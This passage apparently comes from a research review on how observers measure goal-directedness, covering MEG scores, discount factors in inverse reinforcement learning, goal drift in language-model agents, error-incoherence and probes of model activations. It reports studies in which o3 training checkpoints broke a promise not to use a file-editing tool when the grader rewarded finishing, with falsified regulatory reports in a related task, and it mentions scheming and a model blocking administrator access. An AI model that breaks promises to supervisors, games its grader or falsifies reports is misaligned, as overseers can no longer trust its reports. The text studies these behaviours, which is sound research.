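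Højmark and colleagues then examined four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one training run of OpenAI's older o3 model. None had received safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything they read.

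In a test of honesty, two copies of a model each had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete their task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
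|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87 percent shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. An observer who saw only the 9 percent might conclude that the checkpoint values honesty. The researchers found the same pattern in a task that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

This is good evidence that approval mattered more to the model later in training, though it comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method can still miss important outcomes, because it only compares the parties named in the documents. Højmark and colleagues note that something they did not include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does. They also can't tell whether a model wants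 approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

"The grader's approval" may be too coarse an outcome to measure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to wanting reward are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might want the grader to approve, or it might want a high number in the training record. If a bug recorded a low score for work the grader approved, the model would get the first outcome but not the second.

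### What would settle the choice

Kenton and colleagues give some rules for choosing variables. An observer should record features of the world that matter to someone or that the system could use, and should know how to measure and change each one. Each variable's possible values should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. These rules exclude poorly defined variables, but "gets the cheese" and "ends on the left" both satisfy them.

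An observer can choose between those two only by using trials in which they conflict. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise for a mouse that may want either the cheese or the corner. An observer cannot detect a corner-seeking mouse in a maze where every best way of reaching the corner is also a best way of reaching the cheese. Moving the cheese is therefore not always enough, because a mouse that wants the corner will still reach the cheese if it lies on the only path to the corner.

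Average performance can hide the difference between seeking the cheese and seeking the corner, even when some mazes separate the two goals. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1 percent of mazes, and each maze is scored from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training which tolerates a shortfall of this size can produce such a mouse. They propose training on the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of its best possible score. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, those are mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In theory, this prevents the mouse from learning to ignore the cheese. In their experiments, existing versions of the method made this less common but did not always eliminate it.

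An observer can use the same idea without retraining the mouse, by testing it where the candidate goals would lead to the most different behavior. The test can only distinguish between goals the observer has already listed. After Langosco and colleagues saw programs run to the end of CoinRun levels, they needed further tests to check whether the programs were moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end. The results favored moving right. The researchers also found that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so an observer may need to choose the outcome separately for each part of a system.

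How finely an observer needs to distinguish between possible goals depends on where the system will be used. Suppose a mouse could be trying to reach either the cheese or the corner where the cheese sits. If the cheese will always be in the corner, both goals predict the same behavior, and the observer has no practical reason to choose between them. If the cheese might move, the observer should test the mouse with the cheese somewhere else before the system is used. Rajcic and Søgaard might also ask whether the mouse wants cheese or any food. If that difference matters, the observer can test the mouse with bread.

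## How long a period to consider

A hungry mouse walking down a corridor comes to a crumb worth 1. If it stops to eat, a door closes ahead of it and it gets nothing else. If it walks on, three steps later it reaches a piece of cheese worth 10. The mouse always walks past the crumb.

Suppose an observer tests the hypothesis that the mouse wants as much food as it can get, but counts only what it eats in the first step. Eating the crumb earns 1 and walking on earns 0, so the mouse, which always walks on, makes the worse choice every time. Under the signed version of MEG, which is negative for systems that do worse than random, it scores −0.69 nats and looks averse to food. If the observer counts four steps instead, walking on earns 10 and the same mouse scores +0.69 nats, the maximum.

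Counting two or three steps still gives −0.69 because the mouse has not reached the cheese yet. The score then jumps from one extreme to the other, so an observer cannot tell from the short test that a slightly longer one would reverse the verdict.

The reversal can still occur if a discount factor γ replaces the cutoff. Seen from the crumb, the cheese is worth 10γ³, which is more than 1 only if γ is above about 0.46.

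| Discount factor | Value of the cheese, seen from the crumb | Signed score for seeking food |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.29 | +0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.69 |

### Assuming the wrong discount factor

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the observer infers what the food is worth, so a wrong discount factor distorts the inferred reward. An observer who assumes that the mouse is optimal and that γ is 0.9 will conclude that the cheese is worth at least 1.37 crumbs. A second observer, who also assumes that the mouse is optimal but sets γ to 0.4, will conclude that it is worth at least 15.6 crumbs. Both conclusions explain why the mouse walks on, but they lead to different predictions elsewhere. If the mouse can choose between the cheese and a pile of 12 crumbs at the same distance, the second observer expects it to take the cheese, but it will take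 the crumbs.

To work out how much harm a wrong discount factor can do, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard models of behavior can't guarantee that the inferred reward is any closer than about 0.5 to the true one.

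The reason is potential shaping. Suppose a mouse can go from its nest to a box directly or by way of a mat. Take any reward function, add 900 for stepping onto the mat and subtract 1,000 for stepping from the mat into the box. With a discount factor of 0.90, the later loss counts as 900 and the changes cancel. With a factor of 0.89, it counts as only 890, so the route over the mat gains 10, which may be enough to change the mouse's choice. An observer who assumes 0.90 treats the two reward functions as the same goal, though they can make a mouse with a discount factor of 0.89 behave differently. If the error in the discount factor is smaller, adding and subtracting larger amounts will produce the same reversal.

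This is a worst case, and few mice care that much about a mat. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid the problem by restricting which rewards to consider, provided the true one is still included. In the corridor, where only food has value, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.90 just raises the minimum value of the cheese from 1.37 crumbs to 1.42.

Comparing systems that share a goal but differ in patience can help identify the goal. For example, doctors may agree on what is good for patients but take them off ventilators at different speeds. Cao and colleagues' proof that a second discount factor can reveal the reward assumes that the observer knows both factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the assumed factors are wrong. Either no reward function explains all the experts' behavior, or exactly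 one does, up to a constant, and it may be false. The second outcome is more dangerous because a unique answer looks correct. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, however, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the behavior largely revealed both the reward and the horizons.

When learning from an expert's demonstrations, a horizon shorter than the expert's can be useful. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how far a learned policy can fall short of the expert's. The limit is the sum of two errors. One comes from having too few demonstrations, and its formula includes the factor 2/(1 − γ)², where γ is the learner's discount factor. This factor is 200 when γ is 0.9 and 20,000 when γ is 0.99. The other error comes from planning less far ahead than the expert does, and it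 disappears as γ approaches the expert's discount factor. With little data, an intermediate γ can therefore work best. Xu and colleagues propose learning the horizon along with the reward, choosing the combination that best predicts demonstrations held back from training.

This is good advice for copying an expert, but it doesn't justify using the shorter horizon to infer what the expert wants. A learner that looks one step ahead could copy the mouse perfectly by assigning a reward to leaving crumbs alone.

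All these results assume that a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each step of delay. Most IRL algorithms make this assumption, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes, but some researchers have considered hyperbolic discounting, where the value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a mouse divides the value of food t steps away by 1 + 4t. At the crumb, the crumb is worth 1 and the cheese 10/13, or 0.77, so the mouse eats the crumb. One step earlier, the crumb is worth 0.2 and the cheese 0.59. If a side passage there reaches the cheese in the same number of steps without passing the crumb, the mouse will take it. No single discount factor γ explains both choices, because each step of delay would shrink both values by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged.

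### What tomorrow can reveal about next week

An observer does not always have to wait for the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system directed at a distant outcome is at least as directed at any earlier state that carries all of its influence on that outcome. Let D be the system's decisions, T the later outcome and S the earlier state. If knowing S means that the decisions provide no further information about T, then

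MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

where each score uses the best-fitting utility function over the variable in question. MacDermott and colleagues call S a pseudo-terminal goal, because the system steers toward it as if it mattered for its own sake.

Any utility function over next week's outcome can be converted into one over tomorrow's state of the world by giving each possible state the average utility it leads to next week. These averages don't depend on the system's policy, because its decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's state. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, and both predict the system's behavior equally well. An observer who searches all utility functions over tomorrow's state will include the converted one, so the best score for tomorrow can't be lower than the score for next week.

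In the corridor, whether the mouse has eaten the crumb after one step determines whether it will get the cheese. The matching utility function gives 1 to "crumb eaten" and 10 to "crumb not eaten", and the mouse scores 0.69 for it. A one-step test can therefore detect that the mouse is steering. The first observer went wrong by assuming that the mouse's utility was the amount of food it had eaten so far.

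A cruder record can miss some of the steering. Suppose the mouse has a third option, an empty side passage, and still always heads for the cheese. It scores ln 3, or 1.10 nats, for getting the cheese. If the observer records only whether the mouse has eaten the crumb after one step, it scores ln(3/2), or 0.41, because two of the three options leave the crumb uneaten. If the observer records which way the mouse went, it scores 1.10 again. The theorem covers the record of the mouse's direction but not the record of the crumb, which leaves out information about whether the mouse will reach the cheese.

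The theorem is also less useful when a system keeps acting after Tuesday. Decisions made on Wednesday can affect next week without passing through Tuesday's state, so a test that ends on Tuesday covers only the decisions made by then. The inequality implies that if the best possible score for Tuesday's full state is zero, those earlier decisions weren't directed at next week's outcome either. A high score doesn't prove that they were, since a flexible enough utility function over a detailed state can fit almost any behavior.

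The short test also cannot distinguish a means from an end. A mouse on its way to cheese and a mouse that dislikes crumbs both leave the crumb uneaten. The observer can tell them apart by removing the cheese and making sure the mouse knows it is gone, since only the mouse that dislikes crumbs will still leave the crumb.

### Goals that change partway

The modeler also chooses how long a goal has to last. In one of their balloon experiments, Orseau and colleagues made the triangle head for one balloon, then turn around before reaching it and go to the green one. The table gives the length of each description of the triangle's moves.

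| Description | Length in nats |
|---|---|
| Device | 64.5 |
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.1 |
| Agent that may switch goals | 30.3 |

If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the odds favor the triangle being a device by about a trillion to 1, but allowing an agent to change goals makes the odds favor it being an agent by about 700 trillion to 1.

Orseau and colleagues let an agent's goal change, but each change lengthens the description. The probability of a change at step t is 1/(t + 1), so it is 1 in 10 at step 9 and 1 in 100 at step 99. Allowing for changes adds at most ln(t + 1) nats to the description of an agent that never switches, or about 4.6 nats after 100 steps. With four possible goals, a switch at step 30 adds about ln 31 + ln 4, or 4.8 nats. Listing a move directly takes ln 4, or 1.4 nats, so a new goal has to account for about four moves before it shortens the description.

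The penalty for switching goals gives a reason to require some persistence. Without it, an observer could fit goals to any path the triangle took by choosing, at each step, whichever balloon made the latest move sensible. Those goals would explain nothing, because naming one of four balloons at each step takes as many nats as naming one of four directions. Orseau and colleagues' formula for the penalty is a reasonable default, though someone who expects goals to change often could choose a smaller penalty.

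A short observation can also leave the goal itself unclear. Between steps 3 and 19 of this run, the method ruled out the magenta balloon but couldn't show which of the other three the triangle was heading for.

### Whether language models keep a goal

Goal drift is the tendency of an AI agent to move away from its assigned goal over time. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models, all now long out of date, manage a simulated investment fund. They told a model either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. They then used news articles and emails to pressure the model toward the other goal, without instructing it to switch.

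The drift score was the amount by which this pressure reduced the share of the budget that a model invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80 to 60 percent gave a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for models told to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions. Telling them to pursue only that goal reduced drift considerably.

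In a harder test, the models had to make money first, as a means to reducing emissions later, and switch to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 of its runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought the right stocks after the switch when there was no outside pressure, but it increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the first phase got longer. Its latest purchases alone suggest that it returned to its original goal, but this is less certain when the whole portfolio is considered, because it still reflects decisions from the first phase.

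In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, which have since been superseded. They scored the portfolio as it stood at each step instead of adding up all investments so far, so a model that corrected its mistakes could return to a score of zero. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero for 30 steps.

The newer models did much worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Versions that reasoned before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the experiments. A 30-step run without drift is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when it takes over another agent's work. The size of the effect also depends on the task, since it differed in a simulated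 emergency room where the models decided which patients to treat first.

In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then edited its original instructions to make low emissions the goal from the start. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. This behavior counts as nearly total drift if measured against the new instructions, but as perfect persistence if measured against the old ones.

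Neither description establishes that the models had a lasting goal, because they may only have been repeating what they did before. Arike and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they replaced a model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. Filling the same space with one repeated token had much less effect, so text length was not the main cause. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. But a model that copies its earlier behavior will look steadfast over a long run with an unchanging goal, so the goal has to change partway through to distinguish pursuing it from repeating a pattern.

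These experiments all concern goals given in a prompt. Arike and colleagues point out that goals a model acquires in training may behave differently, and those goals matter most for scheming, in which a system hides its aims.

### Mistakes that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether failing models consistently pursue the wrong goal or just behave erratically. They run a model many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and divide its error into two parts:

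error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose a mouse aims for a spot on the floor. If it stops 3 cm too far right on average, with a variance of 1, its error is 3² + 1 = 10 and its error-incoherence is 0.1. If it stops 1 cm too far right on average, with a variance of 9, its error is still 10 but its error-incoherence is 0.9.

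The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The tendency of harder questions to take longer therefore does not fully explain the rise.

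Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but it can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

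Critics objected that this goes well beyond the evidence. In replies to the post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. Another defended the main result, calling the link between task length and error-incoherence extremely robust. The second researcher also accepted the critics' point that a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

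Error-incoherence compares separate runs, which is the main difficulty in using it to answer questions about persistence. A mouse that should fetch cheese might instead pick one of four corners at random each morning and spend all day trying to get there. Its error across many days would be mostly variance, even though it pursues a wrong goal with complete consistency within each day. The first researcher acknowledged that consistency within a run is a separate property that they did not study, so the results don't rule out an agent like this mouse.

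The result also may not extend to cases where developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they expect bias to dominate if the training objective is wrong and models become very capable.

### Finding the horizon by experiment

An observer can measure a mouse's patience instead of assuming it. The observer first offers the cheese and piles of crumbs at the same distance, so that delay doesn't affect the choice. If the mouse is indifferent between the cheese and ten crumbs, the cheese is worth ten times as much as a crumb. The observer then lengthens the corridor. A mouse that passes the crumb when the cheese is 21 steps beyond it, but stops to eat when the cheese is 22 steps beyond it, has a discount factor of about 0.9. A mouse with a factor of 0.5 would stop when the cheese is only four steps beyond the crumb. Repeating the test with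 both foods farther away shows whether a single discount factor is enough to describe the mouse's choices.

A comparable test for an AI agent would vary the length of the run, change the goal partway through, and sometimes have the agent take over unfinished work. The observer should score both what the agent does after each change and what it leaves in place from before.

How long a goal must last to count depends on what the observer needs to predict, so no experiment can settle it. If a mouse seeks cheese this week and bread next week, someone setting a trap for tonight needs to know only that it seeks cheese now, while someone choosing bait for the whole month needs to know that its goal changes.

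## Whether any one set of choices is correct

If how long a goal must last depends on what an observer needs to predict, the other modeling choices may depend on it too, in which case no one set of choices would be correct for everyone. Some researchers draw that conclusion. Others think some sets are better because they predict more or hold up when conditions change. Still others expect the system's internal workings to determine which set is correct.

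### The argument that every frame is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues set four conditions for agency and argue that each one depends on an arbitrary commitment by the observer.

The system must be an individual, separate from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, an observer of a learning program can count its random-number generator and whole neural network as part of the system, or only the network's last few layers.

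The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues say that in a causal model, whether a system counts as the source of its actions depends entirely on which variables the observer included.

To count as pursuing a goal, a system must have one, but an observer can attribute a goal to anything that has outputs. The observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless.

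Finally, the system must adapt. A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the observer regards it as one fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input.

Abel and colleagues describe this argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof. Some of their claims are also modest. They say that in some cases two plausible sets of causal variables give different answers about the source of an action, and that many systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. Other systems could get the same verdict in every reasonable frame.

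The last step also has a gap. Because each condition for agency depends on the frame, Abel and colleagues infer that agency does too. But suppose a rock is adaptive and has no meaningful goal in one frame, and has a meaningful goal but isn't adaptive in another. Both conditions vary with the frame, yet the rock is not an agent in either. Abel and colleagues could reply that the observer makes each choice separately, and so can combine the choices that make the rock adaptive with those that give it a meaningful goal. They would then have to show that the combined frame is still reasonable.

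*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different problem, an infinite regress. If an outside agent has to draw the boundary around a system, something else must draw the boundary around that agent, and so on. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of what makes something an agent. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict a mouse's behavior, because they can draw a boundary around the mouse without anyone having drawn one around them.

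### Goals that the system cannot affect

Rajcic and Søgaard criticize behavioral measures using a series of odd cases. One is the grid with no cheese, where no move is better than any other. They argue that this case shows the behavioral definition is too permissive, because it counts any agent as directed toward anything the agent can't influence.

However, MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero under MEG for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behavior could get in the empty grid, so all behaviors there are equally goal-directed. They are equal only in the sense that none of them gives any evidence of a goal. A hungry mouse may want cheese just as much when there is none, but an observer would have to put some back to find out.

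Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that comparing a system's performance with its abilities, as Everitt and colleagues do, might also deal with such cases. But the comparison gives no answer for the empty grid, where the actual, random and best possible performance are all the same, so the formula gives 0/0.

In their black-hole case, they think that whether the mouse counts as pursuing a goal depends on how the observer models the situation, since left and right could be different states with the same utility. For a fixed utility function, the modeling makes no difference, because the mouse can't affect its utility and the score is again zero. But if the observer records which way the mouse turned and searches for the best-fitting utility function, a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 nats for turning left, not for reaching the black hole.

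### How finely to specify a goal

A harder problem is how much detail to put into the goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants it with olives but not on its own, and whether getting legal rights to the cheese would satisfy it. An observer who describes a goal with a list of statements can always describe a narrower one by adding another statement.

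An observer can often choose between two particular descriptions by comparing their scores. Suppose a mouse can go in four directions, which lead to cheddar, brie and two empty corners, and the experimenter shuffles the locations before each trial. If the mouse goes to the cheddar half the time and the brie half the time, it scores 0.69 nats for seeking cheese but only 0.14 for seeking cheddar. If it always goes to the cheddar, it scores 0.69 for cheese and 1.39 for cheddar.

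No one can run this test for every possible refinement, because the refinements never end. Even the list of refinements that matter in practice could be long. If a language model may be trying to block administrator access, its goal might be to block every administrator or just one, and to do so permanently or only until it finishes a task. Each distinction needs its own experiment, so Rajcic and Søgaard have a good practical objection even if the goal itself is definite.

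### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice looking for the same cheese. Each can smell it and considers the other's decision when choosing where to go. If mouse A moves away from the cheese, mouse B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

Leaving B out of the model can reverse the conclusion about whether A is seeking cheese. Suppose B is faster than A but can't smell, so it copies A's first step. If A steps toward the cheese, B overtakes it and eats the cheese. If A steps away, B runs in the wrong direction, and A turns around and gets the cheese. An observer who ignores B sees A take the wrong first step every time and gives A a signed score of −0.69 for seeking cheese, while an observer who treats B's copying as part of A's environment gives A +0.69.

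This works only while B's habit is fixed. If B learns to expect a bluff, each mouse's best policy depends on the other's. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and standard methods for calculating probabilities no longer apply. Game theory offers other methods, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The observer also has to make assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating and what each knows.

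Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness is intractable when agents influence one another. But the mice may still have definite goals, just as chess players try to win even though nobody can calculate perfect play. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this, since they say that a failure to measure something may only show that the modeling framework is inadequate.

They argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They still consider the measures useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. They would rather run realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, but whoever runs a simulation still has to decide what to record, for how long, and what counts as persisting.

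### Whether depending on a frame makes a verdict arbitrary

Someone walking forward on a train might be moving at 1 meter per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Speed depends on the frame, but once the frame is fixed, the answer is not up to the observer, and a simple rule converts one answer into the other. Frames for agency have no general conversion rule yet, and Abel and colleagues name a precise definition of frames as a natural next step.

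*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar view. In its framework, whether something is an agent depends on which features the observer tracks and over what horizon. But this is "not an arbitrary observer effect", because those choices help specify what the observer is studying. Comparisons between systems are valid only if the choices match.

Matched comparisons can be much more stable than the scores. The next table compares the mouse from earlier, which goes to the kitchen through one of two tunnels, with a second mouse that gets there on only 80 percent of evenings. Each row uses a different list of the available options.

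| Options listed | Always arrives | Arrives 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel A, tunnel B, stay home | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Left side of tunnel A, right side of tunnel A, tunnel B, stay home | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| Tunnel A, tunnel B, ten different spots at home | 1.79 | 0.97 |

The scores vary widely, but the more reliable mouse always ranks higher. With the signed score, this holds for any list of options that includes a way to fail. The choice of list therefore matters little when judging which of two mice is more strongly directed at the kitchen.

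Changing the outcome variable is different, because that part of the frame states the question. Either the mouse that goes to the cheese or the mouse that goes left can rank higher, depending on whether the observer records cheese or sides. The two observers can both be right, since one asks how strongly each mouse seeks cheese and the other asks how strongly it seeks the left. It would be odd to call an answer arbitrary just because it depends on the question.

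### What makes one frame better than another

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If any are, the choice isn't entirely arbitrary. They mention one candidate, from Dennett, who holds that the patterns a stance reveals are real. An observer could choose the frame that predicts or explains the most.

Raw MEG scores are a poor way to compare frames, since an observer can raise a score just by listing more useless options. It is better to compare how well the frames predict the same events. Suppose the cheese has always been on the left, and a mouse has always gone there. One observer thinks the mouse wants cheese, and another thinks it wants to be on the left. Each gives their own prediction a 95 percent probability on every trial. An experimenter then moves the cheese to the right for ten trials, and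 the mouse follows it in nine of them. This result is about 17 billion times as probable under the first observer's predictions as under the second's.

Both observers in this example predicted the original trials equally well, and the accuracy of their predictions differed only when conditions changed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the conditions may be how to separate "true" goals from spurious ones. A true goal would still predict behavior under the new conditions, while a spurious one would fit only the conditions in which the observer found it.

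Scores from a single set of conditions can be badly misleading. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. Suppose one mouse starts by turning into a maze, where it takes the correct turn toward the cheese at ten forks in a row, adding 6.93 nats to its score. A second mouse would take the same turns in that maze, but it goes the other way at the start and finds ten forks that lead nowhere, so its choices there add nothing to its score.

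More recently, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, considered the boundary of the system by asking when an observer may treat several agents as one. They use causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Roughly, the simple model passes if changing something in the detailed model and then summarizing the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simple model.

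Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the actor and critic, the two parts of a learning system. Kenton and colleagues had offered an alternative diagram that merges the two into a single agent, but hadn't argued for it. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the merged diagram is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. On very slippery ice, for instance, the actor and critic together switch to aiming left, as a single agent that wants the reward would. However, the merged diagram cannot represent a frozen critic, so an observer can rely on it only while the critic is free to learn.

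Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude empty goals, such as constant utility functions, by requiring a non-trivial agent to behave differently in at least two settings of the rest of the model. The observer must still choose a definition of rationality, because some groups count as a single agent under one definition but not under another.

An observer could also check whether a verdict stays the same across all reasonable frames, and trust it if it does. Agreement among all the frames is more informative than a majority, because anyone can inflate a majority by varying a detail to turn one frame into twenty. But every frame may share the same omission. For example, observers who never thought of the warm pipe could try many action lists and horizons and conclude every time that a mouse heading for the pipe wants cheese.

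Predicting the system's behavior under changed conditions is probably the strongest of these criteria, because a set of modeling choices can fail to do it. But the observer still has to decide which changes matter.

### Looking for goals inside the system

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to relying on behavior at all. It argues that if observers infer agency only from behavior, behavior becomes the definition of agency, even though it can easily mislead them about what is happening inside. The toy mouse that replays a list of recorded moves illustrates this. Someone who opens it up will find the list and no sense of smell, without having to test it by moving the cheese.

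Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use the internal dynamics more formally. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the system sees only part of the world's state. They check whether the system's internal states change as beliefs about the hidden part should, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. They don't test whether a goal improves predictions, so they don't have to choose a rival explanation such as random behavior. But consistency is a weak requirement unless the observer also rules out flat utility functions, under which every action is optimal.

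Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They start by comparing two ways of generating a policy. The first is to pick actions at random, and the second is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that the second way is more likely to produce it.

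There are too many reward functions to calculate the score directly, so a classifier is trained to guess which procedure produced a policy. If both procedures are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 to the second, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, are another option. They are simpler to describe, and doing well on them should require looking further ahead.

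For the language model experiment, Xu and Rivera trained versions of Meta's now outdated LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some versions learned from every token in a text (dense training) and others from one random token (sparse training). A classifier then learned to use the models' activations to tell the two kinds apart. When applied to models trained on a different set of math problems, it rated the one-token models most likely to be sparse, then models trained on ten tokens, then the dense ones.

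This shows that the classifier can detect a difference in training across two datasets. It is much less clear that the difference has to do with goals. Learning from one token in a worked solution gives a model less feedback, but there is no obvious reason this would make the model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check against, and that the classifier may be detecting quirks of the fine-tuning process.

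One of their own tests on simpler systems supports this worry. They took programs that had learned to drive a simulated taxi and changed 70 to 80 of each program's actions so that it got stuck in loops. Their classifiers rated the broken programs about as goal-directed as the working ones.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such classifier could work in general, because different systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned. This evidence is limited because they tried only a few classifiers on raw weights, and a network's activations may be easier to read.

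Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a goal may not be entirely inside the system. A mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its brain then represents only "yellow", and whether it is seeking cheese depends partly on what is yellow in its surroundings. They also cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and others, who studied how mice learn tasks and found brain activity that tracked how far a mouse had progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

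### What probes found in a language model

Arghal and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence in their maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B. They first measured how often its moves were optimal, which was 97.3 percent of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7 percent in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favoring one direction. It also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to open a door. Its detours to the useless key were an exception to this record.

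Behavior alone can't show whether a model made a wrong move because it was only weakly pursuing the goal or because it had the goal's location wrong. To distinguish the two, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether a given square of the maze held the model, the goal, a wall or open space. Together, these predictions form a map of the maze as the model seems to represent it.

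In 11 by 11 mazes, the best probe identified 75.7 percent of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was imprecise about walls. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from inaccurate beliefs about the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

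That figure is hard to judge because a map with the goal in a random wrong place would also make some wrong moves count as optimal. Overall, about 87 percent of the model's moves were optimal in the true maze, compared with 82.5 percent on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to forcing the map to show a single position each for the model and the goal when the activations leave those positions less certain. Allowing several candidate positions explained more moves than the true maze did, but it also lets a move count as optimal more easily.

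They also looked for plans by training decoders to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model had reasoned about its move and 66.5 percent afterward, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. So the activations contain some information about later moves, but not a reliable plan.

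### The same choices, moved inside

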